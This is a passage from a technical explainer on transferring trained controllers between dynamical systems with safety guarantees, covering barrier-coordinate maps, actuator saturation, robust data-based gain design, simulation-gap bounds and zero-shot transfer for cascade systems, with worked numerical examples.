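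The benefit appears when a stable controller is unsafe. Take a floor robot that obeys velocity commands in two directions, dx₁/dt = u₁ and dx₂/dt = u₂, and has to stay inside the square where both positions lie between −1 and 1. Suppose training has produced v₁ = −z₁ + 4z₂ and v₂ = −z₂. Both eigenvalues are −1, so the source is stable. But if the robot uses the same controller directly from (0.5, 0.9), the 4z₂ term drives x₁ up to 1.52 before it returns. After the transfer,

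u₁ = ½(1 − x₁²)(−z₁ + 4z₂), u₂ = −½(1 − x₂²)z₂

with each z computed from its own x. From the same start, z₁ climbs from 1.10 to 4.76, which is a long way on the source, but x₁ only reaches 0.983 and then turns back. The program never needed to know about the walls.

### When there are fewer inputs than states

The floor robot has one input for each state, so B is invertible and the equation for u always has a solution. Most machines have fewer inputs than states, so their inputs can change the state's velocity only in some directions. The equation may then have no solution, because the mapped velocity may require a change in a direction the inputs can't produce.

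The cart from earlier is the standard example. Engineers call it a *double integrator*, because integrating its input twice gives its position:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u

Here x₁ is the position and x₂ the velocity. The source has the same form, with z₁, z₂ and v. If the barrier map acts on each variable separately, so that x₁ = tanh(z₁/2) and x₂ = tanh(z₂/2), the chain rule requires

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)artanh(x₂)

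The cart cannot follow this formula. At a position of 0.9 and a velocity of 0.5, the formula requires the position to change at a rate of 0.104, but the position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, which is 0.5. The input u does not appear in the first equation, so no value of u can make the two rates equal.

For a general system, let N be a matrix whose rows are all the independent directions that the inputs cannot reach, so that NB = 0. A transferred controller exists for the map Φ and the gain K only if

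N[DΦ(z)(A + BK)z − AΦ(z)] = 0

for every z. If B is invertible there is no such N, and any smooth map will do. Otherwise the condition rules out most maps, including the componentwise barrier map on the cart. This is one reason why a theorem about transfer has to come with conditions for the existence of the transferred controller.

The question also arises between two linear systems with different matrices and no safe set. *Theoretical Development of Controller Transfer applied to Dynamical Systems* (2020) gives conditions under which a controller can move between such systems, and an algorithm that designs its transferable and non-transferable parts. *Model-based adaptation for sample efficient transfer in reinforcement learning control* (2023) is more permissive, converting each source input into the target input whose effect on the state is closest in the least-squares sense. That may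 work well enough for saving training time, but it cannot support the safety proof above. On the cart, the least-squares input leaves all of the error in the first equation, so the trajectories immediately stop being partners.

For the cart there is a better map. One can choose the position map freely and then let the velocity be whatever follows from it:

x₁ = tanh(z₁/2), x₂ = ½(1 − x₁²)z₂

Now x₂ is the rate of change of x₁ by construction, so the first equation holds. Differentiating x₂ once more brings in the input, which has to be

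u = ½(1 − x₁²)v − 2x₁x₂² / (1 − x₁²)

With the trained controller v = −z₁ − 2z₂, this becomes

u = −(1 − x₁²)artanh(x₁) − 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂² / (1 − x₁²)

The last term brakes the cart more strongly as it approaches a buffer at speed. When the cart starts at position 0.8 with velocity 1.2, this controller turns it back at 0.970, whereas without the transfer it hit the buffer.

The earlier finding that no controller can make the whole strip between the buffers forward invariant concerned a cart already touching a buffer and still moving outwards. For a cart strictly inside the strip, some amount of braking is always enough, and the transferred controller brakes at least that hard. When the cart starts at 0.8, the controller's first input is −9.2, although a steady −3.6 would have been enough. At a position of 0.99 with the same velocity, its input is −146. Close to a buffer, the controller brakes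 about twice as hard as a steady brake would have to. The braking required in both cases grows without limit as the distance to the buffer shrinks, so the guarantee assumes an actuator that can brake as hard as the controller requires.

An older transformation in optimal control also differentiates until the input appears. As *State-constrained optimal control with the theory of functional connections* (2026) describes it, the transformation rewrites a constraint c(x) ≤ 0 as c(x) + ½a² = 0, where a is a new variable. It then differentiates this equation p times, where p is the number of derivatives needed to reach the input, and treats the pth derivative of a as the new input. Every choice of that new input gives a trajectory that respects the constraint. A program could therefore search without any constraint, as it does on the source in the Harbin method.

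Changing coordinates causes difficulty when the best trajectory touches the limit. In the Bryson–Denham problem, where a double integrator must be moved with the least control effort under a position limit, the new input grows like one over the square root of the time left before contact. If the designer bounds the new input, the trajectory can approach the limit but not reach it. A barrier map places the limit at infinity, which also rules out contact. This hardly matters for a cart that should keep away from its buffers, but a process that runs most cheaply at its highest permitted temperature would always have to stay a little below it.

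Mahmud and colleagues do not have to satisfy the matching condition, because they only rewrite the target system, without requiring it to behave like a linear source. *Safety aware model-based reinforcement learning for optimal control* (2021) applies the barrier map separately to an output and its derivative, and the first transformed equation contains no input. The drawback is that the method has to learn a controller for a nonlinear system, so it loses the exact LQR solution and the convergence theorems that go with it.

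### Safe sets with other shapes

The barrier formula only produces boxes, with a fixed lower and upper limit for each variable, and Mahmud and colleagues list this among its limitations. Other diffeomorphisms can produce other shapes. For example, x = z/√(1 + |z|²) maps the whole plane onto a disc, and stretching the disc gives an ellipse. But no diffeomorphism can map the plane onto a plane with a hole in it, because every loop in the original plane can shrink to a point, while a loop around the hole would have to cross it. So if the robot has to avoid a pillar in the middle of the floor, no map of this type covers the whole safe set.

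In *Safety Embedded Control of Nonlinear Systems via Barrier States*, Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou (2021) avoid the problem by adding a variable instead of changing coordinates. They take a barrier such as 1/h(x), where h is the function that defines the safe set, which becomes infinite at the set's boundary. They then add the difference between this barrier and its value at x = 0 as an extra state, w, with its own differential equation. A controller that uses x and w to stabilize the enlarged system also keeps w bounded, so h(x) can never fall to zero.

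If w were only a copy of the barrier, it would be redundant, and in some cases no controller could stabilise the enlarged system. Almubarak and colleagues therefore add a term that would pull w back to the barrier's value if the two differed. The term is zero while they are equal, so it does not affect the safety argument.

Their linear example has two states, one input and one unstable eigenvalue, and the state must avoid a disc of radius 0.5 around the point (2, 2). They linearise the enlarged system around zero and choose gains that place its controllable eigenvalues at −3 and −5. The controller is linear in x and w but nonlinear in x alone, and in simulation it steers the state around the disc. No condition like NB = 0 arises, because w is determined by x and does not have to match a source. The theorem is weaker, though, because it guarantees safety only in some neighbourhood of zero,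 whereas a diffeomorphism covers every state in its image.

### Measurements and model errors

A transferred controller has to convert x to z before acting, and the conversion magnifies errors near the boundary. With limits of −1 and 1, an error of 0.005 in x becomes an error of 0.01 in z when x is 0, but 0.70 when x is 0.99. At 0.99, a slightly wrong sensor could also easily give a reading of 1 or more, which has no barrier coordinate.

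Mahmud and colleagues face this problem because they assume that sensors measure only some of the state variables, so a program has to estimate the others. A standard estimator works in the original coordinates, where its errors may look harmless. They therefore designed an estimator whose correction term compares barrier coordinates, and they analyse its errors in those coordinates. The estimator requires each sensor to measure a single state variable, not a mixture. The scalar controller reacts only slightly to such errors because the factor 1 − x² offsets most of the magnification. Its input is −1.043 at 0.99 and −1.025 at 0.995. A controller without such a factor could react much more strongly to the same error.

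Errors in the model are more serious. Suppose the scalar target is really dx/dt = 1.2x + u, so that it grows 20% faster than the source. With the transferred controller for k = 2 it follows

dx/dt = 0.2x − (1 − x²)artanh(x)

The pull towards zero fades near the boundary while the error persists, so the state returns to zero from below about 0.946 but leaves the safe set from above it. Training a larger gain on the source, k = 10, raises this threshold to about 0.9965, but the threshold never disappears. A steady outside push has much the same effect as the error. The untransferred controller u = −2x returns the state to zero from every start despite the same error, since it leaves dx/dt = −0.8x.

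In the source's coordinates, the faulty target follows dz/dt = 0.2 sinh z − z. The first term grows exponentially and the second only in proportion to z, so if z starts large enough, it becomes infinite in finite time. The trajectory is then not complete, which is where the proof of safety fails. The controller u = −2x would correspond on the source to v = −z − sinh z, whose pull toward zero also grows exponentially, but a program that tunes only linear gains cannot find it.

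The map between coordinates is more robust than the controller. Mahmud and colleagues allow for unknown parameters, such as friction coefficients, and learn them during operation. They explain that their trajectory lemma still holds in that case but fails if the model omits part of the dynamics, so unmodelled effects could lead to a safety violation.

Zhang and colleagues combined the transfer with an algorithm that learns the uncertain part of the system during RL. This is difficult with RL data because each state depends on the ones before it, and the states that a program visits change as its controller improves. They call these problems data cascading and data evolution, and report that their algorithm overcomes them and learns more accurately. What a program learns on the source can help on the target only if the two share the uncertain part. For example, no algorithm can learn about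 extra friction from source data if that friction exists only on the hazardous machine.

A designer can also choose a controller that pushes harder near the boundary. If the cost is the integral of z² + u², with the scalar plant written in barrier coordinates, the best controller has an exact formula. For positive x it is

u = −x − √(x² + z²), with z = 2 artanh(x)

and for negative x the signs reverse. On the faulty target this gives dx/dt = 0.2x − √(x² + z²), which is negative for every positive x, so the 20% error does no harm. But the controller needs an input of −6.4 at 0.99 and −8.7 at 0.999, and the input keeps growing as x approaches 1, whereas the transferred controller for k = 2 never needs more than 1.2 in either direction.

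## Whether the guarantee survives actuator limits

The safety proof for a transferred controller assumes that the target receives exactly the input the controller computes. A real actuator can only deliver inputs up to some magnitude M. If the computed input is larger, the actuator delivers M in the same direction (*input saturation*). The source and target velocities then no longer match, x(t) stops following Φ(z(t)), and the theorem does not cover the motion. Limiting inputs during training does not prevent this, because the transfer replaces the trained input with a different one.

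On the scalar plant with the barrier map, the transferred controller's largest input is 1.20 when k = 2, about 1.60 when k = 3 (reached near |x| = 0.76), and about 4.7 when k = 10.

Clipping does little harm here if M is above 1. With k = 3 and M = 1.1, the actuator clips the input whenever |x| is between about 0.40 and 0.99. At x = 0.9, clipping slows the state's inward movement from a rate of 0.56 to 0.2. The direction stays inward because the rate under full input is x − M, which is negative for every x below M. The plant remains stable and safe, although proving this takes a new argument instead of the one based on matched trajectories.

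With an input limit of 0.8, however, full input at x = 0.85 still leaves an outward drift of 0.05, and the state reaches the boundary after 1.39 time units. Only states with |x| below 0.8 can return to zero, regardless of the controller or how long it has trained.

### Recoverable states

Hu and Lin (2001), in *Null Controllability*, define the *null controllable region* as the set of all states that bounded inputs can steer to zero. These are the recoverable states. Suppose a linear system has one unstable direction, and the coordinate q along it follows

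dq/dt = λq + βu, with λ > 0

Full input can overcome the growth only if |q| < |β|M/λ, so the recoverable states form a strip. The stable directions decay without control, so they don't restrict which states are recoverable. For the scalar plant, λ and β are both 1, and the strip is the interval |x| < M.

A recoverable state may still have to leave the safe set on its way back. The cart has no unstable eigenvalue, so on an endless rail even a weak brake could eventually bring it back from any state. Between buffers at 1 and −1, a cart moving right at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2M) to stop, so its position p must satisfy

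p + v²/(2M) < 1

With M = 3, a cart at 0.8 can avoid a collision only if its outward speed is at most 1.10. The earlier start, at 0.8 with a speed of 1.2, exceeds this limit, so it ends in a collision under any controller.

In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) distinguish the constraint set, which the user specifies, from a set that the available inputs can make forward invariant. The usable part of a safe set is its largest subset that these inputs can make forward invariant, which can be smaller than the overlap between the safe set and the recoverable states.

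### Clipping with more than one state

On the scalar plant, a clipped input still pushes the state the right way. With two states, one input has to serve both, and clipping can leave it serving the wrong one. Favez, Mullhaupt and colleagues, in *A Globally Stabilising Controller under Saturated Input for Linear Planar Systems*, give an example that contains the scalar plant as its first state:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −0.5(x₂ + u), with |u| ≤ 1

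Without control, x₂ decays, so every state with |x₁| < 1 is recoverable. The gain u = −6x₁ − 3x₂ places both closed-loop eigenvalues at −2. But at x₁ = −0.8 and x₂ = 2.8, it gives an input of −3.6, which the actuator clips to −1. Bringing x₁ back toward zero requires a positive input, so x₁ instead passes −1 after about 0.1 time units, and no input within the actuator's limits can then bring it back.

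The controller spends the whole actuator on a state that would have decayed anyway. Feeding back only x₁ avoids the failure but leaves x₂ to decay at its own slow rate. Favez and colleagues therefore use

u = −6x₁ − 3x₂(1 − |x₁|)

and clip the result. The second term fades as x₁ approaches the edge of the recoverable strip, and they proved that this controller returns every recoverable state to zero.

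A smaller gain is not necessarily safer when the actuator clips. In *Condition for Bifurcation of the Region of Attraction in Linear Planar Systems*, Favez, Srinivasan and colleagues compared u = −2.7x₁ − 1.5x₂ with u = −1.4x₁ − 1.5x₂ on the same plant. Both stabilise the plant when the actuator has no limit. With clipping, the first still stabilises it from an unbounded set of states, including (0.5, 1.5), but the second does so only from inside a closed curve, which excludes (0.5, 0.8). A theorem that requires only a stabilising controller on the source can therefore accept two gains that behave very differently once the actuator clips the control input.

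The transferred controller for the cart can also turn a recoverable state into an unrecoverable one. Suppose M = 4 and the cart starts at −0.8, moving away from the left buffer at a speed of 3. Full braking would stop it at 0.33, but the transferred controller starts with an input of +34. This is because the map compresses distances near both buffers, so when the corresponding source state moves at a constant speed, the cart has to speed up as it leaves the buffer. With an unlimited actuator, the cart passes the centre at a speed of 6.2, brakes at up to 29 and turns back at 0.98. With the limit, the actuator delivers only +4. By −0.46 the cart is moving too fast to stop before the right buffer, and the controller is still accelerating it.

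Controllers designed for safety can fail in the same way. Gacsi and colleagues simulated an inverted pendulum with a standard safety filter, which replaces each desired input with the nearest one that keeps the state in the constraint set. The filter is provably safe without input limits, but when they clipped its output to between −0.75 and 1.25, the pendulum left the set. The same thing happened with a simulated 8,850 kg vehicle braking on a road that was more slippery on one side. Their method predicts the motion under a backup controller that respects the limits, so it intervenes earlier. It kept both systems within bounds.

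### Building the limit into the transfer

One way to keep the original proof valid is to use the transferred controller only in states where the actuator never clips its output. Gacsi and colleagues use this idea for their backup controllers. They clip the output of a stabilising controller and prove that an ellipse is forward invariant if clipping happens only outside it.

The same reasoning works for the cart. Under the trained controller v = −z₁ − 2z₂, the set

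z₁² + (z₁ + z₂)² ≤ c

is forward invariant on the source for every c. Its image under the map is therefore forward invariant on the target, provided that the actuator can deliver every input the controller computes there. With M = 4, c can be 12. The image then includes carts at rest up to 0.84 from the centre, and carts passing the centre at up to 1.73. Full braking could handle 2.83 at the centre, so this guarantee gives up a good part of the usable set. It also excludes the cart at 0.8 with a speed of 1.2, although this actuator could stop it.

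*A Transfer Learning Method for Safety Control of Linear Systems* imposes saturation constraints on the transferred controller, because changing the controller can otherwise produce invalid inputs. It also derives conditions under which a controller that meets these constraints exists. The guarantee of safety and stability then depends on those conditions and on a source controller that stabilises the system.

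Some conditions are unavoidable in any method of this kind. The set that the guarantee covers has to lie within the usable part of the safe set, so on the scalar plant with M = 0.8 no choice of map can extend it beyond |x| < 0.8. If the actuator must never clip, the trained gain matters too. Replacing the barrier map with x = L tanh(z/2) shrinks the covered set to |x| < L and multiplies the largest input by L:

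| Trained gain k | Largest input for L = 1 | Largest L for a limit of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.69 | 0.17 |

A controller trained to respond faster therefore covers a smaller set. An engineer who knows the target system's actuator limit can choose the training objective to suit it, for example by penalizing control effort more heavily, but this requires choosing the actuator before training.

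### Designing for the limit directly

An engineer who has a good model of the target can design a safe controller more directly, without a source system or learning. Lacerda and Silva (2026), in *Safe control design for uncertain linear systems under input saturation*, compute a linear gain K and an ellipse xᵀPx ≤ p that the clipped controller keeps forward invariant. The ellipse must contain all permitted starting states and lie inside the safe set. A and B need not be known exactly, as long as they are a weighted average of known extreme cases.

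The controller may saturate inside the ellipse. To allow for this, Lacerda and Silva use a *generalised sector condition*. Let ψ be the difference between the delivered input and the computed one, Kx. For a system with one input and any second gain G, the condition is that

ψ(ψ + Gx) ≤ 0 whenever |(K − G)x| ≤ M

The condition means that the delivered input lies between Kx and (K − G)x. If Kx is within the limit, ψ is zero and the condition holds. If Kx is above M, the actuator delivers M, which is less than Kx but at least (K − G)x. The same argument applies at the negative limit.

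The quantity xᵀPx serves as a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from zero that has to fall along every trajectory. Its rate of change is linear in the input, so if xᵀPx falls under both Kx and (K − G)x, it also falls under any input between them, including the clipped input. On the scalar plant with M = 0.8, for example, K = −3 and K − G = −1.01 are both stabilising. The second gain keeps the input within the limit up to |x| = 0.79, so the guarantee covers almost every recoverable state, even though the actuator clips Kx once |x| exceeds 0.27.

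In general, a computer has to find P, K and G together, which is difficult because the conditions contain their products. Lacerda and Silva instead solve for W = P⁻¹, KW and GW. Once they fix one remaining scalar, all the conditions become *linear matrix inequalities*, which standard software solves efficiently. Maximising the trace of W, the sum of its diagonal entries, enlarges the ellipse.

Their first example is an unstable system with two states and two inputs, each limited to 0.3:

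dx₁/dt = 0.8x₁ + 0.7x₂ + u₁ + u₂

dx₂/dt = −0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ + u₁ + u₂

The safe set is the disc of radius 1. The first controller covered every start within 0.4 of zero, and this radius could then be extended to about 0.82. It could not reach 1 because, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, x₁ grows at a rate of 0.8 and the two inputs together can offset only 0.6, so the state leaves the disc. The actuator limits still allow it to return to zero later, so this starting state is recoverable but outside the usable part of the safe set.

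The second example is a mass on a spring with friction, with a single input limited to 0.5. The mass, the stiffness and the friction coefficient can each be up to 50% above or below their nominal values, which gives eight extreme cases. The design produced the gain

K = (−0.1231, −1.0461)

and an ellipse that can cover at most about 71% of the safe disc. At the edge of the largest such ellipse, this gain calls for inputs of up to 0.91, nearly twice what the actuator can deliver, and the guarantee still holds. Lacerda and Silva describe the ellipse as conservative and suggest that the cause may be their use of a single Lyapunov function for all eight cases.

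By contrast, the transferred controller for the scalar plant could not tolerate even a 20% model error near the boundary. However, the direct design uses a linear controller and elliptical sets, so it would leave out the corners of a square floor, whereas the barrier map covers the whole square if the actuators are strong enough. Unlike training on an LQR, the direct design also does not minimise a running cost.

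## Training on a similar system and bounding the difference

A source system rarely matches the target exactly, and a transfer based on a change of coordinates may tolerate only small differences near the boundary of the safe set. Other methods assume that the two systems differ. An engineer states or measures a bound on the difference, and the proof must cover every target within that bound.

### How much error one gain can tolerate

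Suppose the source is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and training has produced the gain K = −0.9. The closed loop on the source multiplies the state by 0.3 at each step. The target is x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), with a and b unknown, but the point (a, b) lies within a distance ε of (1.2, 1). On the target the same gain multiplies the state by

a − 0.9b = 0.3 + (a − 1.2) − 0.9(b − 1)

The magnitude of the last two terms together is at most ε√(1 + 0.9²) ≈ 1.345ε, so that of the closed loop is at most 0.3 + 1.345ε. The closed loop is stable for every such target if ε is below about 0.52.

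Safety requires a smaller ε than stability does. If the safe set is |x| ≤ 1 and disturbances of up to 0.2 act at every step, a state on the boundary can move to 0.3 + 1.345ε + 0.2, which stays within the set only if ε is at most about 0.37. For ε between 0.37 and 0.52, the target system is guaranteed to be stable, but its state may leave the safe set.

The tolerance depends on the gain:

| Gain K | Closed loop on the source | Largest ε for stability | Largest ε for safety |
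|---|---|---|---|
| −0.79 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| −0.9 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| −1.5 | −0.30 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The first row is the LQR gain for Q = R = 1, so the cheapest gain on the source tolerates less error than the gain of −1.2, which brings the source to zero in one step. Going beyond −1.2 makes matters worse again, because the gain multiplies any error in b. No fixed gain guarantees stability for ε above 0.64. (Domain randomization replaces the stated distance with a collection of sampled models.)

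The engineer has to supply ε, and nothing in the calculation reveals a wrong value. Suppose the engineer believes that ε is 0.3, but the target is (1.7, 0.6). With K = −0.9, the closed-loop coefficient is 1.16, so a state of 0.1 leaves the safe set after 16 steps even without disturbances. Distance alone can't distinguish this target from (1.7, 1.4), which is equally far from the source but has a closed-loop coefficient of 0.44, because its input is stronger than the source's and makes up for its faster growth.

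A single measurement on the target can show that a gain is stabilising, even when the known bound on the target's distance from the training system, here 0.64, is too loose to show it. Suppose disturbances are at most 0.05, and one step from x = 0.5 with u = −0.45 takes the target to 0.22. The closed-loop coefficient then lies between 0.34 and 0.54, so the gain is stabilising. The step was also safe to try, since no target within that distance could have taken the state beyond 0.64.

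### Combining plentiful source data with a few target samples

With more states, one step is no longer enough, but a few steps can still rule out most of the candidates. Li, De Persis and colleagues (2022) built a design method on this idea in *Data-based Transfer Stabilization in Linear Systems*. They assume that data from the source are plentiful and data from the target are scarce, for example because the target is unstable.

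Each source of information restricts the target's A and B:

- The target must be consistent with its own recorded states and inputs, given a limit on the total energy of the disturbances. With one state and one input, a single sample leaves a strip in the (a, b) plane, which is infinitely long. With n states and m inputs, at least n + m samples are necessary before the set becomes bounded.
- The target must lie within ε of the source, where ε limits the norm of the difference between the two matrices [A B]. This gives a ball around the source.

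The true target lies in the overlap of the two sets. Li and colleagues look for one gain K, together with a positive definite matrix P and a number β > 0, such that

(A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ − P ≤ −βI

for every A and B in the overlap. (For matrices, ≤ means that the difference has no positive eigenvalue.) This is the Lyapunov condition for stability in discrete time, and here it has to hold for infinitely many systems at once.

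A standard argument called the *S-procedure* turns these infinitely many conditions into one. Each of the two sets consists of the systems for which some quadratic expression in A and B is zero or negative. Call these expressions f_T for the target data and f_ε for the ball. The Lyapunov condition has the same form, f_c ≤ 0. If there are non-negative numbers τ_T and τ_S such that

f_c ≤ τ_T f_T + τ_S f_ε

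for all A and B, then f_c ≤ 0 wherever both f_T and f_ε are zero or negative, which is the whole overlap. Writing Y = KP turns the problem into a linear matrix inequality, and the gain is K = YP⁻¹. Under some further technical conditions nothing is lost in this step, so the computer finds a gain whenever one K and one P exist for the whole overlap.

If the source data are noisy, the source system is known only up to an ellipsoid of candidates. Li and colleagues therefore put a ball around the least-squares estimate of the source, with a radius equal to ε plus a bound on the estimation error. The rest of the design stays the same.

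The first case study has one state. The source system is (1.021, 0.041), ε is 0.025, and there is one noisy sample from the target. The resulting gain is −17.76, or −24.63 when the source data are also noisy. The example shows how the method works but does not really need the target sample, because a gain of −17.76 stabilises every system within about 0.039 of the source, which includes every system within ε.

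The second case study shows the benefit of using both kinds of data more clearly. It is an unstable chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, sampled every 0.01 seconds, with ε = 0.1. At this sampling rate, the source's B has a norm of only about 0.06, so the ball includes unstable systems on which the inputs have no effect. No gain can stabilise those. Four target samples are also too few on their own, since a bounded set needs six. But the overlap was small enough for a common gain, which stabilised the target and 100 other systems drawn at random from the overlap. Li and colleagues repeated the design for 100 values of ε between 0.01 and 10, with 100 sets of target data for each. Their method found a gain much more often than a standard robust design that used only the ball. As they increased the noise, it also did better than a design based only on the target data.

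This method designs a controller from data without reinforcement learning, since it involves no trial and error and minimises no objective function. It transfers information about A and B from the source system rather than a trained controller, and the resulting gain may not even stabilise the source.

The theorem also guarantees only stability. With bounded disturbances, the state stays in some neighbourhood of zero, but the design neither limits the size of that neighbourhood nor accounts for a safe set. Without disturbances, xᵀP⁻¹x is a Lyapunov function for every system in the overlap, so every ellipse xᵀP⁻¹x ≤ c is forward invariant. An engineer could therefore restrict starting states to the largest such ellipse inside the safe set, though it may be small because its size was not a design objective.

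The method also needs samples from the target system. In the reactor study, the test inputs are random numbers between −50 and 50, and an input of 50 moves one of the states by nearly 3 in a single step. Running that experiment on a hazardous machine would require a separate argument that it is safe.

The engineer again supplies ε. If it is too small, the true target may lie outside the overlap, and the theorem no longer applies to it. The engineer can detect the mistake if the two sets do not overlap at all, but with only a few samples they often overlap anyway. *Incremental Data Driven Transfer Identification* (2026) instead combines data from a similar system with data from the true one in a closed-form estimate of A and B, and bounds the estimate's error at each time step. Such a bound could serve as the radius of the ball.

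### Reusing the source's modes

Another way to save target data is to transfer only the properties that the two systems share. *Transfer Learning for LQR Control* does this with the systems' *modes*, another name for the eigenvalues of A. It uses impulse responses, which are the outputs that follow a single unit input. With one input and one output and n distinct modes σ₁ to σₙ, the response at step t is

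M(t) = w₁σ₁^(t−1) + … + wₙσₙ^(t−1)

Identifying such a system from scratch takes 2n samples, because the n modes and the n weights are all unknown. If the modes are known from other systems, only the weights remain, and about n samples are enough, which is the 50% saving the paper reports. The method uses n + 1 samples, so the paper's three-state example needs four samples instead of six, a saving of one third.

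The procedure first computes the modes of every source system from long recordings and collects them in a dictionary. It then tries every set of n modes from the dictionary. Each set is the set of roots of a polynomial with coefficients α₁ to αₙ, and if it is the right one, the target's response must satisfy

M(n+1) + αₙM(n) + … + α₁M(1) = 0

The procedure selects the set of modes with the smallest error in this equation. In the example, two sources supplied a dictionary of five modes, and the procedure picked out the target's three with zero error. The target's whole impulse response can then be calculated, and the LQR gain can be computed from it. But the number of sets to compare grows quickly, reaching about 17 trillion with 100 modes in the dictionary and ten in the target.

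Here the measured error serves as ε, so nobody has to guess how similar the systems are. For six targets whose modes were not all in the dictionary, the gain was more accurate when the error was smaller. But the paper has no theorem that derives a stability guarantee from the error. With one input and one output, the test is also a single equation, so a wrong set of modes could satisfy it almost exactly by coincidence, and measurement noise would make this harder to detect.

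### A bound that depends on state and input

A single number such as ε is the same for all states. In the scalar example, the next states of the target and the source differ by (a − 1.2)x + (b − 1)u, which is at most ε√(x² + u²). This difference is zero when x and u are both zero, and grows with the state and the input. A *simulation-gap function* γ(x, u) generalises this by limiting how far the target's next state can be from the one predicted by the model. An engineer can then use any robust control method to design a controller for the model as if disturbances of up to γ(x, u) acted on it.

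In this line of work, the source is a simple mathematical model and the target is a detailed physics simulator that stands in for the real machine. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, represent γ by a neural network. They run the model and the simulator from a grid of states and inputs, and train the network so that its output stays above the observed differences between the two. To cover the points between the samples, they add a margin based on *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function can change.

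One of their test systems is linear. It is a robot whose wheels let it move in any direction, with the model

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.3u(t)

for each of its two coordinates and speeds of up to 1. At the sampled points, the bound for the first coordinate was at most 0.11. The published constants then add an allowance of about 0.2 for the unsampled points, so the total is about 0.31, slightly more than the robot can move in one step. Most of the bound therefore comes from the spacing of the grid rather than from any observed difference. A finer grid would reduce it, but collecting the data and training the network already took about a day and a half.

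A deterministic bound also does not account for randomness. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller based on an earlier deterministic gap function, which was meant to steer a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, around obstacles in the Gazebo simulator. They ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point, and the robot hit something in 44 of the runs because the simulated sensors and motors are noisy.

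Their new function bounds the difference between the model's next state and the *average* next state in the simulator. They estimate the average by repeating each sampled step 1,000 times, and bound the estimation error with Chebyshev's inequality. If the variance is at most M and the average is over N repeats, the estimate is off by more than d with probability at most M/(Nd²). A controller designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same start. In the second test, a simulated pendulum had to keep its angle between 0 and 0.2 and its velocity between −0.5 and 0.5. Judged by the average of 1,000 runs, the new version kept the pendulum within these limits, while the deterministic version did not. The stated guarantees were 95.95% for the robot and 93.8% for the pendulum.

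Those percentages apply to the average trajectory, and keeping the average safe is a weak form of safety. If half the runs hit the left wall and half hit the right wall, their average still passes safely down the middle. Sangeerth and colleagues leave robustness for the actual trajectory to future work.

The published figures also do not support the percentages. With the stated variance bounds and tolerances, Chebyshev's inequality gives about 57% for the robot. The bound on the robot's position error is about 0.11 per step, but the robot can move at most 0.01 in a step. A disturbance of that size in the same direction at every step would carry the robot away whatever its controller did. The pendulum has the same problem: the bound on its velocity error is about 0.12 per step, but the motor can change its velocity by at most 0.015. The collision-free runs are encouraging experimental evidence,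 but a worst-case proof with these numbers can't explain them.

Here the bound comes from simulator data and from estimated variance and Lipschitz constants. If those estimates are too low, γ may be too small at unsampled states. If the simulator differs from the real machine, the guarantee covers only the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap on real data, which would require running the hazardous machine over much of its state space.

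### Training on part of the dynamics

Sometimes the engineer knows where the mismatch comes from, having deliberately left something out of the source system. For example, a quadrotor has to tilt to move sideways. Its tilt affects its position but not the other way round, a structure engineers call a *cascade*. A program can learn faster on a reduced model in which it chooses the tilt directly. On the full machine, a second controller has to track the requested tilt, and it always lags a little, which creates the mismatch.

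*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* limits the loss of safety caused by this lag ("zero-shot" means that no further training takes place on the target). The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the full system stays in its safe set up to a chosen time T:

P(safe up to T) ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

The terms are:

- δ is the expected number of time steps outside the safe set that training allows on the reduced model. The probability of leaving the set at all can't be higher than this number.
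- L measures how strongly an error in the tilt changes the probabilities of the next position and velocity.
- e₀ is the expected tracking error at the start.
- α, which is below 1, is the factor by which the tracking error shrinks at each step.
- β measures how much a change in the requested tilt adds to the tracking error.
- D limits the total expected change in the requested tilt over the whole run.

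The proof first bounds the mismatch in a single step by L times the tracking error. These mismatches add up over the run. Each tracking error shrinks by the factor α at every step, so its total effect is at most 1/(1 − α) times its initial size, which gives the last term.

For example, if δ = 0.025, L = 0.2, e₀ = 0.05, β = 0.5, D = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 0.895. A slower tracking controller with α = 0.8 lowers this bound to 0.775. If the learned controller keeps changing and D rises to 3, the bound for α = 0.5 falls to 0.355. The time T does not appear in the formula, but it affects the bound through D, which normally grows with the length of the run. Training with a smaller δ can compensate for a small transfer term, but not for one that exceeds the acceptable risk by itself.

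The constant L compares probability distributions by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With Gaussian noise, halving the noise roughly doubles L, so the theorem's guarantee is weaker for more predictable machines. Without noise, two slightly different tilts lead with certainty to two different next states. The total variation is then 1 however small the difference in tilt, so no finite L exists.

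The paper tests the idea on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The quadrotor must fly to the point (9, 9) without its horizontal position exceeding 9, so the goal lies on the boundary of the safe set. A policy trained on the reduced model flew the full model from 100 starting states with each of several tracking controllers. The natural frequency of the tracking loop, which sets its speed, ranged from 2 to 12 radians per second, and its damping ratio from 0.2 to 1. Failures occurred only when the frequency was 5 or lower and the damping ratio 0.6 or lower, where the tracking error was also largest. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but the simulator's equations contain no noise, so the theorem gives no number to compare with these results.

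The engineer can estimate α and β by testing the tracking controller on its own. D is harder to estimate because it depends on the commands the learned controller gives on the full machine, and the paper leaves a way to guarantee it in advance to future work. If any of these constants is too low, the real probability of staying safe may be lower than the bound. The theorem also assumes that the two models move identically whenever their tilts agree. A wrong mass or a gust of wind breaks that assumption, and none of the terms accounts for it.

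### Making the target imitate the source

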